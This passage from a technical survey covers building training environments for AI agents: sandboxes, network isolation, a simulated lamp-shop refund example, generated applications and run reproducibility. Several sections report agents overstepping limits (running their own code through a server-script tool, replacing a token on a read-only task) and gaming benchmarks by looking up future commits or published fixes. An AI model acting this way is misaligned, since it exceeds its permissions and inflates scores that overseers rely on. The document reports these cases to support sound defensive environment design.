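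Evidence on whether screens make agents less accurate is mixed. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that command-line agents beat screen-based agents by 27–47% on phone tasks, with about half the steps, but the 45 tasks were chosen to favour commands. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same models the same operations through a screen and through an API. Scores differed by at most four points in four competitions on navigation and on marking objects in scenes and videos, and the screen scored higher in two. These tasks were unusual, but the design isolates the interface better than the phone study does. For strong models, cost and speed are now better reasons than accuracy to avoid the screen. For small models, accuracy is still a strong reason: in Bechard and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-31B completed 46.1% of tasks from a terminal and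 25.0% in a browser.

Giving an agent several interfaces at once helps in some cases but not others. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks when it had both a terminal and a browser, more than with either one alone. Sonnet 4.6 didn't improve with the combination, because it used the browser for jobs that needed only a few commands. When Fan and colleagues added tools to desktop agents, success rose by 4.0 percentage points for a model that reasons before acting and fell by 5.9 points for one that does not. Even the reasoning model called a tool on only 24% of the tasks where one could help. Rewarding tool use raised it from 3% to 33% on spreadsheet tasks, but accuracy on new tasks didn't improve.

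Whichever setup the builder picks, the model should see the same kind of input in training as in use. Fan and colleagues shortened the screenshot history and dropped the screenshot that follows a successful tool call. Making this change only after training lowered the score by 3.9 points. A model trained with the change scored 37.8%, compared with 33.0% for the version with full history, at about half the input cost.

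### Where the actions run

The simplest place to run the agent's actions is inside the training program. The environment is then an ordinary object in memory and a tool call is a function call, so there is no network delay and almost nothing to start. However, Kolavi and colleagues note that nothing isolates the environment from the trainer. This is fine for the calendar example, where the model can only supply arguments to three functions, but not for running code that the model has written. Many environments of this type therefore pass the risky work to a separate sandbox and keep only a thin layer in the training program.

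A container gives each attempt its own files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has its own small kernel and very little simulated hardware. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, such as Android. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that offers all three and a pool of ready-made containers for short, self-contained jobs. DeepSeek uses containers mainly for software engineering and tool use, microVMs for security tasks and computer use, and full virtual machines for software that needs a particular operating system or heavy graphics.

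| Where actions run | What separates it from the host | Start-up | Memory per copy | Copies on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | Nothing | Almost none | That of an ordinary program object | As many as memory allows |
| Container | Own files and processes, shared kernel | 10 s (web application) to about 94 s (code repository) | About 0.5 GB at highest density; 1.7–2.6 GiB for web and desktop applications | At least 3,200 |
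| MicroVM | Own kernel | Slower than a container | About 2 GB at highest density | At least 800 |
| Full virtual machine | Own complete operating system | Usually the slowest | Highest of the four | – |

The densities are Huang and colleagues' production figures. The memory figures beside them are the average available to each copy, calculated by dividing the platform's 250 TB among its roughly 160 machines and then among the copies. Machines can hold this many sandboxes because the sandboxes mostly wait for the model to produce its next action. About 90% of them used no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested.

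The web and desktop figures are from *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which measured eight environments running side by side in Docker, the most common container system. One desktop environment took 2,654 MiB, so 512 would need about 1.3 TiB. The paper's system keeps one copy of the application running and gives each attempt private data, which cut the 2,654 MiB to 837 MiB with no loss of task success.

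Start-up time depends heavily on what has to load. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) prepares a code repository without a container in 23.6 seconds, about a quarter of the time its container baseline took. Setting up the container's separate view of files and processes accounts for part of the difference. At a larger scale, downloads cause delays. When Huang and colleagues launched 8,192 containers on ten machines, fetching each complete disk image first lengthened the job from about 35 minutes to over an hour. Programs in the images they sampled read only 4–13% of the data, so DeepSeek now fetches files only when programs read them.

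Starting sandboxes in advance also shortens the wait. But *Sandman* (2026), a report on a production sandbox service, found that this reserved more processor time, and could not show that it made steady training faster.

Stronger isolation can also improve realism. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes first running everything in gVisor, a security layer between a container and the kernel. As tasks became more complicated, some hit subtle differences from ordinary Linux, and the team moved those to microVMs. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a simpler policy of giving every task its own microVM. That seems sensible for a team that runs a lot of untrusted code and has enough memory, but it would mostly be a waste for an environment with a fixed set of database tools.

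### Saving and copying a starting state

Eight attempts at a task need eight identical starting points, and copying gigabytes of files for each one is slow. A copy-on-write file-system snapshot avoids most of the copying. The original files become read-only, and each attempt gets an empty layer on top. The layer stores the parts the agent changes, and the agent reads everything else from the original files. Deleting the layer restores the starting state.

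Yan and colleagues tested copy-on-write on a simulated shop with a 3.6 GB database. Creating a private copy took 0.071 seconds with copy-on-write and 5.476 seconds without it, and each copy used 0.11 MiB of extra storage instead of 3.67 GiB. A group of eight attempts, each with its own copy, would therefore need under 1 MiB instead of about 29 GiB.

A disk snapshot doesn't include anything held only in memory, such as a half-completed form or a running program. A microVM snapshot can also include memory. DeepSeek uses this to pause attempts when another job takes over the GPUs and to resume them later. Restoring either kind of snapshot doesn't undo changes in outside systems, such as a sent email.

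If the system replaces the stored state while the application is still handling a request, old and new data can mix. When Yan and colleagues deliberately provoked this, it happened in all 100 trials. It never happened when their system stopped new requests and let existing ones finish before switching. The section on making runs repeatable covers giving each attempt its own database copy and login session.

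### Network access, credentials and leaked answers

A sandbox should start with no network access and get only the connections the task needs. On DeepSeek's platform, each sandbox has a list of permitted destinations, so a task might be able to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. The list can change between stages, for instance allowing downloads during preparation and blocking them once the agent starts. The permitted services also have to be reliable, because a package server outage can cause a good attempt to score zero.

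Credentials need similar care. The shell command in the address example only works with an access token for the customer software. If the token is in an environment variable, the model can read it, print it and use it for anything the token allows. Bechard and colleagues recommend keeping it in a small program outside the sandbox that adds the token to approved outgoing requests, although their own test system did not do this. They also argue for restricting the account behind the token instead of the list of commands, since a single permitted `curl` command can reach the entire API. Narrow tools aren't a dependable limit either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent that lacked a suitable tool ran its own code through one that creates server scripts. In another task, which only asked for a feed's access token, three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one, which a read-only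 account would have blocked.

Isolation also makes it harder for an agent to earn a good score by cheating. Builders often make coding tasks by taking a real project's repository from just before someone fixed a bug and asking the agent to fix it. If the sandbox contains the full version history, the real fix is in a later commit. One researcher warned Barber and Denain that a model might cheat by checking out future commits or looking up a solution. If copied fixes pass while honest attempts fail, training makes copying more likely.

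The builder therefore has to remove all history after the starting commit, including on other branches and tags, and block access to the public repository. This may not be enough, because Huang and colleagues found agents looking for answers in leftover files and logs, and in package services that carried newer releases of the software they were supposed to write. Limiting the package server to releases from before the fix would prevent agents from finding answers there. DeepSeek also uses separate accounts for the agents that build environments and the agents that train in them, and removes leftover files before saving an environment. These precautions have to be in place before training starts, because a correct final result doesn't show how the agent reached it.

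Blocking the web makes the job less realistic, because programmers often look things up. A builder who wants the agent to practise research can provide a stored collection of pages, after checking that it doesn't contain the answer.

In 2026 several laboratories found that their test set-ups had left agents connected to real outside systems. A configuration file records the intended isolation, so the builder has to test the actual isolation from inside the sandbox, using the agent's own account and tools. The test should try to reach an outside website, the training servers, a neighbouring sandbox and the grader's files, and should search for readable credentials. All of these attempts should fail, while requests to the permitted services succeed. The test needs to run again whenever the disk image or the network rules change. It also needs to run when the agent takes over, because a test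 during preparation could miss a download connection that nobody closed afterwards.

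## Building a simulated application: database, tools and starting data

An isolated sandbox still needs an application inside it. For office work, the application usually consists of a database, tools that read and change it, and starting data. A small shop shows how these parts fit together.

### An invented example: refunding a lamp

The shop, its customer and its records are invented. Dana Reyes writes to the support desk from dana@example.com: "The lamp I ordered with the two mugs flickers. Can I have my money back for it?" The agent has to refund the lamp but not the mugs. The environment fixes the simulated date at 15 March 2026 so that the right answer is the same whenever the attempt runs.

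| Table | Columns | Starting rows |
|---|---|---|
| `customers` | id, name, email | 311, Dana Reyes, dana@example.com |
| `orders` | id, customer_id, status, delivered_on | 1042, 311, delivered, 2026-03-03 |
| `order_items` | id, order_id, product, quantity, unit_price | 1, 1042, mug, 2, $18 |
| | | 2, 1042, lamp, 1, $60 |
| `refunds` | id, order_id, item_id, quantity, amount, status | none |

The `customer_id` in `orders` is a foreign key, a value that must match a row in another table. If order 1042 had a `customer_id` of 312 but customer 312 didn't exist, a search by Dana's email address would find nothing and no agent could finish the task. *BehaviorPilot* (2026), which describes a pipeline for generating environments, therefore requires every identifier to be unique and every foreign key to match an existing row. The database doesn't store the order's total of $96 (2 × $18 + $60) because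 the code can compute it, and a stored copy could disagree with the items.

The agent has five tools, which cover all four CRUD operations (create, read, update and delete):

| Tool | Operation | Effect | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_orders(email)` | Read | Lists a customer's orders | No customer has this email address |
| `get_order(order_id)` | Read | Returns the order, its items and any refunds | Order not found |
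| `create_refund(order_id, item_id, quantity)` | Create | Adds a pending refund at the stored price | Order or item not found; order not delivered; quantity below one or above what remains to refund |
| `update_refund(refund_id, quantity)` | Update | Corrects a pending refund | Refund not found; refund already paid; invalid quantity |
| `cancel_refund(refund_id)` | Delete | Removes a pending refund | Refund not found; refund already paid |

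The agent also gets a short policy document, which gives the date and two rules: refund an item only within 30 days of delivery, and refund only what the customer asks for. The correct sequence is:

1. `find_orders(email="dana@example.com")` returns order 1042.
2. `get_order(order_id=1042)` returns both items, the delivery date of 3 March and an empty list of refunds.
3. `create_refund(order_id=1042, item_id=2, quantity=1)` adds a pending refund of $60.

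Before the third call, the agent has to work out that 12 days have passed since delivery, so the refund is allowed. The last day for a refund is 2 April. It then tells Dana that the money is on its way. The database has one new row in `refunds` and no other changes, which is what a grader would check.

The design of the tools affects what the agent can learn. Because `create_refund` looks up the price, the agent can choose the wrong item but can't get the amount for the lamp wrong. The tool doesn't check the 30-day limit, so a late refund goes through and the attempt fails. The agent therefore has to apply the rule itself. If the tool enforced the limit, an agent could ignore the policy and rely on the software to catch its mistakes.

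### Worlds built by hand

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, similarly divides the rules between code and policy. The shop's exchange tool checks that the order exists and has arrived, that the items belong to it, that the replacements are available, and that a gift card can cover any difference in price. In the airline, the agent has to work out the baggage allowance and enter how many bags the customer should pay for. The airline's policy also states that the software won't check whether the rules allow a cancellation, so the agent can get this wrong, as human agents often can.

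The team designed the tables, tools and policies by hand and kept them as simple as possible. GPT-4 wrote most of the code that generated the records by sampling from lists of names, products and prices. The code produced 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders for the shop. The shop has 15 tools and 115 tasks, and the airline has 13 tools and 50 tasks.

AppWorld, another hand-built benchmark from 2024, is much larger. It simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has 457 functions that an agent can call and 101 tables with 370,000 rows, and its 1,780 unit tests cover 98% of the code. *Position* (2026), which uses AppWorld for its experiments, describes about 100 fictitious users who are connected to one another, for example as family members or roommates. These relationships give tasks a setting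 that unrelated accounts would lack.

These designs remain useful examples, but a couple of hand-built worlds provide little variety for training. Building by hand doesn't guarantee correctness either. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart to τ-bench, reports that even after revisions, the original contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single fixed answer.

### Generating a thousand applications

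Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, automated the whole process with a pipeline called Agent World Model. GPT-5 writes every part, in this order:

| Stage | What the model writes | Success rate | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A description of an application, such as an online shop | – | $0.43 |
| Tasks | Ten things a user might want done | – | $0.56 |
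| Database schema | Tables, columns and the links between them | 88.3% | $3.59 |
| Sample data | Records that make each task possible | 88.2% | $13.75 |
| Tool specification | Each tool's name, arguments and form of answer | – | $23.74 |
| Tool code | The Python program that carries out the calls | 86.8% | $12.81 |
| Checking code | A function that compares the database before and after an attempt | – | $2.21 |
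| Total | | | $57.09 |

The scenario stage starts from 100 popular website names and expands them to 1,000 applications. It rejects sites that people mainly read, such as news sites, because the agent needs records it can change. It also drops near-duplicates and limits the number of applications per category, since online shops would otherwise dominate the set.

The tasks come before the database because they determine what it must contain. A request to cancel an order needs a table of orders with a status column, and Dana's request would need delivery dates and a table of refunds. The model then works out what starting data each task needs. A task about updating stock, for example, needs a product that is in stock. Writing the tools takes two stages, first a specification and then the code, because one application can need more than 3,000 lines of code. In pilot experiments, code written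 without a specification often had inconsistent interfaces.

The pipeline runs the database, sample data and tool code as soon as the model writes them. If something fails, another model call summarises the error, and the generator tries again with the summary in its prompt, up to five times. Most failures needed only one correction.

The result was 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. If each "sample" in the cost figures is one environment, an environment with ten tasks cost about 57 cents. That is far cheaper than paying experts to write tasks by hand, as CUA-Gym did at first, but those experts checked that their tasks worked.

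The pipeline saves effort by keeping the starting data small. An average environment has 129 records in 18.5 tables, or about seven per table, compared with about 3,700 per table in AppWorld. If a shop has only seven orders, the agent can read them all and never has to learn to search.

Other pipelines start from something more concrete than a website's name. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) infers applications from existing collections of tasks, generates the starting data, and then generates a difficult task that fits the data. This order avoids requests about records that don't exist. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search agent to find documentation for real online tools, and *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) generates a small database and working code for existing tool definitions. Starting from a real tool should make the functions more realistic,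 but its documentation probably won't describe the records that a company has built up over ten years.

### Why quickly generated copies are often buggy

Wang, Xu and colleagues had two language models look for bugs in 100 of their environments. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% of them and judged that bugs blocked 14.0% of the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 83% and 11.5%. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports a much worse result for generated web environments, where only 48.6% of tasks could be carried out before repairs.

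One reason is that self-correction mostly catches crashes. Suppose the generated version of `create_refund` adds the correct $60 row but also changes the status of the whole order from "delivered" to "refunded". The code runs and the server starts, so nothing triggers another attempt. If Dana then asks for a refund on a broken mug, the tool rejects the request because the order no longer counts as delivered.

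A comparison of generators suggests that a successful run is weak evidence that an environment is free of bugs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the environments instead of GPT-5, the success rate for tool code rose from 86.8% to 99%, but the share of environments with at least one bug also rose, from 83% to 89%, though the average number of bugs fell from 2.70 to 2.11. Both models are now several generations old, so current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

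In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. Another 14% came from operations that broke the database's rules, for instance by referring to a row that didn't exist. This second kind of mistake is easy to make when a model writes the tables in one stage and the code that uses them in another.

To save money, the pipeline also accepts a database if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, so an application with 18 tables can go ahead with one missing. Small faults can add up over a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about seven different tools per task. If each tool had an independent 2% chance of a fault that blocks the task, about 13% of tasks would be impossible (1 − 0.98⁷).

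More thorough tests help. In Song and colleagues' pipeline, one agent makes 100 test calls without seeing the code, including calls that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second agent reads the code, the response and the change in the database, and decides whether the tool behaved properly. The environment is kept if at least 85% of the calls pass, so up to 15 of the 100 responses can be wrong. GPT-5.1 classified 57.1% of the tasks in a sample of these environments as blocked. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues, who were comparing a rival system with their own.

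Xu and colleagues also test whether each call changes the database correctly, and Zhou and colleagues keep a set of tools only if it passes every unit test. But a model also writes these tests, often from the same description as the code, and may misunderstand that description in the same way both times. If it misread "within 30 days" as 30 days from purchase, both the code and the test would be wrong, and the code would still pass.

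*CompoWorld* (2026) instead evaluates its environments mainly by testing whether training on the whole collection improves a model, because checking each generated environment directly is difficult. An improvement is good evidence that the collection is useful on average, but it doesn't identify the broken environments, in which an agent can do everything right and still score zero.

Interface bugs cause a different problem. Amazon AGI Lab warns that fake buttons, which do nothing when clicked, leave the agent with only one "happy path" through the site. The agent then fails as soon as a real site does something unexpected.

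### Building backwards from a workflow

In *Echoverse*, from Microsoft Research, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built far fewer applications and put more work into each. They made ten full applications, including email, banking and a lodging marketplace, and two narrower environments for practising date pickers and search filters. They call an environment deep if its interface supports every workflow its tasks need from beginning to end, and if each workflow leaves a database change precise enough to check.

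By this definition, depth depends on the tasks. A simulated bank for transfers, bill payments and disputes needs everything those tasks touch, including balances, permissions and past transactions, but it can leave out the bank's other products. A booking site with many pages is still shallow if it can't record the number of guests.

People first write a handful of scenarios, with example tasks and features. Software agents expand these into a specification and then into testable claims. A claim for the lamp shop might be that after the lamp refund, the order page shows $60 refunded and both mugs can still be refunded. Agents write the database, server code and web pages only after the claims are written. Other agents test each claim by using the interface and reading the database behind it. When claims fail, another group of agents looks for shared causes and assigns the repairs to agents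 that make them and undo any that break something else. The application moves to the next stage when at least 95% of its claims pass and none of the remaining failures is a serious obstacle.

Agent World Model also starts from tasks. The main difference is that its automatic checks mostly establish that the code runs, whereas Echoverse tests whether the finished application can do what the workflows require. That is a much better test, but it covers only the behaviour that a person or agent thought to write down. The Echoverse team was still finding defects when agents attempted the tasks. The lodging site had a guest-count control that a person could use easily but an agent couldn't reliably operate, and the code-hosting application had server functions that weren't connected to any button.

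Pandya and colleagues break depth down into five properties. The examples in the last column apply them to the invented shop.

| Property | Requirement | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fidelity | Controls, permissions and errors follow the real product's logic | The tool refuses to refund an order that hasn't arrived |
| Coherent state | A change appears everywhere it should | The refund appears in Dana's account and in the finance team's list |
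| Workflow depth | An early choice limits later ones | Once the shop has paid the refund, Dana can't exchange the same lamp |
| Authoritative verification | Success depends on stored data, not on what the screen shows | The refund counts only if the row exists |
| Domain value | The workflow is worth improving | Shops pay people to handle refunds |

The first four are requirements for the software, while domain value helps a builder decide whether they are worth meeting. In a small experiment by the same team, covered later with the other evidence on training, a model learned more from deep environments than from shallow ones.

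Deep applications also need believable records. The team used a public collection of real rental listings for the lodging site and 2.55 million comments from a public source for the forum. There is no such source for private email or health records, so the team generated those under strict consistency rules. The lodging site has about 180,000 rows in 23 tables, and the email application has about 5,200 rows in 13.

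### Making the lamp harder to refund

Dana's refund still takes only basic CRUD operations: finding a record, reading it, and adding another. A strong model would probably succeed every time, which would make the task useless for training. The builder can make it harder by changing the records related to the lamp, without adding any tools.

Distractors are records that look relevant but aren't. Suppose Dana bought the same lamp in an earlier order, number 1017, which arrived on 10 February. The search now returns two orders with lamps, and the older one arrived 33 days ago. An agent that refunds the first lamp it sees refunds $60 on the wrong order and breaks the policy. The mugs in Dana's message identify the right order, so the task still has one correct answer.

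*AutoGym* (2026) sets a budget of distractors for each task. Some are near-matching records or outdated values, such as a column of last month's draft figures next to the final ones. Others come from the tools, such as a search that finds 150 results but returns 50 at a time. *DuMateBench* (2026) adds duplicate records, old output files and irrelevant documents, but leaves the inputs that the task needs unchanged. *LOGIGEN* (2026) sets the starting data so close to a rule's limit that one more action would break the rule. In the shop, the equivalent is a lamp that arrived on 13 February, exactly 30 days before the simulated date. The agent may refund that lamp but not one that arrived a day earlier.

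Permissions determine whether an action is allowed, based on who requests it and who performs it. If support staff could refund at most $50 without a supervisor's approval, the agent would have to ask before refunding the lamp, even though the calculation and the tool call would be the same. Yao and colleagues require the agent to confirm a customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, and to refuse requests about anyone else's orders. Agent World Model leaves this out because its tasks assume that the user has already logged in. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an over-eager agent trained this way could view or change data without authorisation.

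The right action can depend on the order's history. If a colleague sent Dana a replacement lamp on 9 March, a refund would compensate her twice, and the agent has to read the notes on the order to learn about the replacement. The agent's own actions also become part of the history. In τ-bench, exchanging an item changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", and the tool then rejects any further exchange. An agent that exchanges one item before asking whether the customer wants to exchange others can't exchange those later.

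Records that several people share create other difficulties. In Echoverse's calendar, cancelling a meeting has to remove it for everyone who was invited. In the shop, another member of staff might already have opened a refund for the same lamp, so the agent should check before creating one. The builder has to store that refund once and have every screen read it. If each screen keeps its own copy, the agent may see the refund on one screen but not another and have no way to tell which is right.

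In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) give the best evidence that distractors help a model learn. Their pipeline first creates the minimum data a task needs, typically about 59 rows, and then adds batches of distractors. They trained models on tasks with zero, one or three of these batches. When there were many training tasks, the models trained with three batches did clearly better on a combined score that included AppWorld and newly generated applications. These models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, so the benefit could be larger or smaller in reinforcement learning. The invented records also lack things like the long email chains that make real office records hard to search.

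Distractors can also spoil a task by creating a second reasonable answer. If Dana asked only about "the lamp" and both lamps had arrived within 30 days, an agent could reasonably refund either one, but the grader would accept only the one the builder intended. Szot and colleagues run a reference solution on the full database, distractors included, and discard any task where it fails. This confirms that the task is possible, but it can't detect the ambiguity, because the reference solution can use the correct lamp's identifier directly. To find the ambiguity, someone has to try the task with only the information the agent will have.

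## Making every run start and respond the same way

The builder fixes the date in the invented lamp shop at 15 March 2026 because the policy allows Dana's refund only until 2 April. If the shop used the computer's clock instead, then from 3 April the agent should refuse the refund, leaving the `refunds` table empty. But the grader would still check for one new row of $60, so an agent that followed the policy would score 0. The refund tool doesn't enforce the deadline, so an agent that ignored the policy could still issue the refund and score 1. Training would then teach the model to break the rule.

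The switch could come in the middle of a training run. Wang and colleagues took about five days to run 1,000 training steps on CUA-Gym. A run of that length starting on 31 March would reward the right behaviour for the first three days and the wrong behaviour for the last two.

Every component has to read the same simulated clock. If only the policy document has a fixed date, the database may still stamp new rows with the machine's time, and a date picker in a browser may open on the real month. The clock also has to move, because otherwise two refunds made one after the other get the same timestamp, and sorting by newest first can't put them in order. A simple solution is to start the clock at a fixed time and advance it by, say, one minute per tool call.

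### Where the differences come from

| Source of variation | What can happen in the lamp shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover state | An earlier attempt's refund is still there, so the tool rejects a new one | Give each attempt a fresh copy of the starting data |
| Clock | After 2 April the policy forbids the refund | Make every component read one simulated clock |
| Random numbers and generated identifiers | The new refund is number 1 in one attempt and 8412 in another | Fix the random seed and number rows from a counter inside each copy |
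| Row order | `get_order` lists the mugs first in one attempt and the lamp first in another | Sort every list, ending with a unique column |
| Concurrency | A read runs before the refund has finished saving and shows none | Handle each attempt's calls in order and finish background jobs before answering |
| Package versions | A new library release rounds prices differently | Fix every version and keep the built disk image |
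| Network content | A page that the agent consults changes or disappears | Block the network or serve stored copies |
| Timeouts and machine load | A busy machine takes 31 seconds over a call with a 30-second limit | Reserve enough resources and record the timeout as a system fault |

Several causes of variation between runs are easy to miss because the software behaves consistently on the builder's own machine. A database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, though the order often stays the same on a small, idle table. This matters more when a search returns only 50 of 150 results, because a different order can change which records appear on the first page. Python can also go through a set of strings in a different order each time the program starts. A version label such as "latest" can point to a different disk image next month, whereas a digest (a fingerprint computed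 from the image's contents) always identifies the same one.

Network access can make a task less repeatable and also change what it measures. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems from real code repositories. In 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes, the agent had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's score fell by much less than the share of fixes it had looked up, so it could evidently solve most of those problems without help. Still, two laboratories testing Opus under these two setups would report scores 14 points apart on the same benchmark.

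### A private copy for every attempt

Leftover state is the most direct threat to group-relative training, which assumes that all eight attempts at a task start the same way. In Echoverse, Pandya and colleagues give every attempt its own copy of the database. An agent can delete half the records without affecting other attempts, and the grader compares the altered copy with the original. When the team changes the starting data, it also regenerates and rechecks the reference database so that the expected answers still match the records the agent sees.

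CUA-Gym's web applications share a running server. Before each attempt, the training program generates a new session identifier and sends the server a structured description of the starting state, a step called state injection. This lets the same mail application open with an empty inbox, a project deadline or a large backlog without any change to its code. Every later request carries the session identifier, and the server applies reads, changes, uploads and resets to that session only. The grader retrieves the initial state, the current state and a list of the differences.

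The list leaves out fields such as `lastViewedAt`, which change when the agent only views something. If any item in an ordered list changes, the server marks the whole list as changed, so a reordered list doesn't look like a partly correct edit.

Sharing a server saves memory and start-up time, but sessions stay isolated only if all the code uses the session identifier correctly. For example, a cache shared across sessions could expose Dana's refund to another attempt. Separate database files make such leaks less likely, though a shared cache in front of them could still cause one. CUA-Gym deletes a session one hour after its last use, so a builder who pauses attempts for longer has to extend that limit. Its desktop tasks restore a virtual machine snapshot instead.

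### Memory, time limits and flaky tests

Two attempts can start from identical data and still get different scores because of the machines they run on. The best measurements of this effect come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which covers evaluation, not training. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest gave each container exactly the memory and processor time the benchmark recommends and killed it as soon as it went over. With no cap, the loosest setting, the model scored 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest, and the share of attempts ending in infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

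Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but changed the score by no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the score by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with the standard library and succeed under either limit.

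A memory limit in training therefore affects which habits the model learns. A tight limit favours programs that use little memory, which may be what the builder wants, but the limit has to be the same for every attempt in a group. Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of memory for each task and a higher limit at which the attempt is killed, so that a brief spike doesn't end it. For Terminal-Bench, a kill limit of three times the guaranteed amount removed most of the errors without making the tasks easier. The right multiple will differ elsewhere. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points over 227 problems.

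There is less evidence on time limits and load. Anthropic noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the effect. The safest design limits the number of steps, since that limit works the same on every machine, and uses a generous limit in seconds only to catch attempts that have hung. Separate queues can also smooth out load. When Bai and colleagues ran 256 browsers on 64 processors, markedly fewer attempts crashed once page loads, screenshots and clicks each had their own queue.

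In coding environments, the tests that grade attempts can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, for instance because they depend on the clock or on the order in which other tests ran. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with three models. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. These figures combine every kind of randomness, including small numerical differences in running the model, so they only suggest how much flaky tests might contribute.

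A builder can check for flaky tests by running the grader many times on the reference solution. If the tests wrongly fail 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 59 runs have a 95% chance. The builder should repair or remove a flaky test rather than rerun it until it passes, because rerunning would also let through solutions that work only some of the time.

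### Invalid attempts and failed attempts

Even a low fault rate per tool call can affect many long attempts. Suppose each call has a 0.5% chance of an infrastructure fault, independent of the others. The chance of completing 50 calls without a fault is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so about 22% of attempts have at least one. If attempts are run in groups of eight, about 87% of the groups contain at least one affected attempt. Keeping the share of affected attempts below 1% would require a fault rate of about one call in 5,000.

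Retrying a failed call helps only if repeating it is safe. Suppose `create_refund` saves Dana's refund, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. A second call returns an error because no lamps remain to refund, so the agent sees a failure even though the refund went through. The training program can prevent this by giving each request a unique number and reusing that number for retries, so that the server can return its original reply when a number repeats.

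When retrying doesn't fix the problem, the builder has to decide whether the attempt failed because of what the agent did, and so scores 0, or was invalid because something outside the agent's control prevented a fair result, and so gets no score. Amazon AGI Lab lists this decision among the main questions in running a reliable training system but doesn't give a rule for making it.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish failed attempts from invalid ones when training a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld. An attempt scores 0 if the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory allowance. It is invalid if a server process crashes, another attempt on the same machine uses up the memory, or damage to the data spreads from one attempt to another. The system removes invalid attempts before computing the group's average.

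The program needs to discard a crashed attempt before it averages the rewards. Suppose seven attempts succeed and a server crash ends the eighth. Scoring each success as 1 and the crash as 0 gives an average of 0.875, so each success has an advantage of +0.125 and the crash has −0.875. If the program discards the crashed attempt only after taking the average, the seven successes keep their +0.125. If it discards the attempt first, every advantage is zero, which is correct because all the valid attempts succeeded.

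Before the team added this rule, stricter isolation and automatic server repair, similar runs had stalled at about 47% of AppWorld tasks. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%. None of the six training choices the paper tested had as large an effect; the largest was 17.4 points. However, the comparison wasn't controlled, and Pu and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer attempts. They also didn't record how many attempts the rule excluded, and any builder adopting the rule should record that number.

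It is hard to tell whether the system or the agent caused a failure, especially when the agent can run its own code beside the server. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model, describes a cautious approach that allows a retry only for specific, listed system errors and attributes every other execution failure to the model. Attempts that can't be judged are marked −1, and the training program has to recognise this marker and exclude them. If it treated −1 as an ordinary score, it would score an attempt with a broken compiler lower than a wrong answer.

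CUA-Gym is more lenient. It retries timeouts and lost connections up to five times, then starts 20 attempts per task and keeps the first 16 valid ones. But it counts malformed model output as invalid along with timeouts, so the model isn't penalized for some of its own mistakes. Four spare attempts also may not be enough. If 22% of attempts were invalid, as in the calculation above, a group of 20 would yield 16 valid ones only about 53% of the time.

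Discarding attempts also changes which ones the model learns from. At a fault rate of 0.5% per call, about 5% of ten-call attempts hit a fault, compared with 22% of 50-call attempts, so attempts at long tasks are discarded more often. Resuming interrupted attempts avoids this bias. *Belayer* (2026) describes saving the container's files, its running programs and the model's conversation at the same point between two actions, so that all three can restart from there. It doesn't cover silent data corruption or changes to outside systems.

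People who run benchmarks must also decide whether to leave out problems that won't run or count them as failures, and different choices make published scores hard to compare. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Pu and colleagues couldn't obtain the disk images for five of the problems and counted those as failures, which could have lowered their score by up to one percentage point.

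### Training on live websites

Pandya and colleagues argue that live websites fail all five requirements that reinforcement learning places on an environment, although letting an agent practise on them could spare a builder much of this work.

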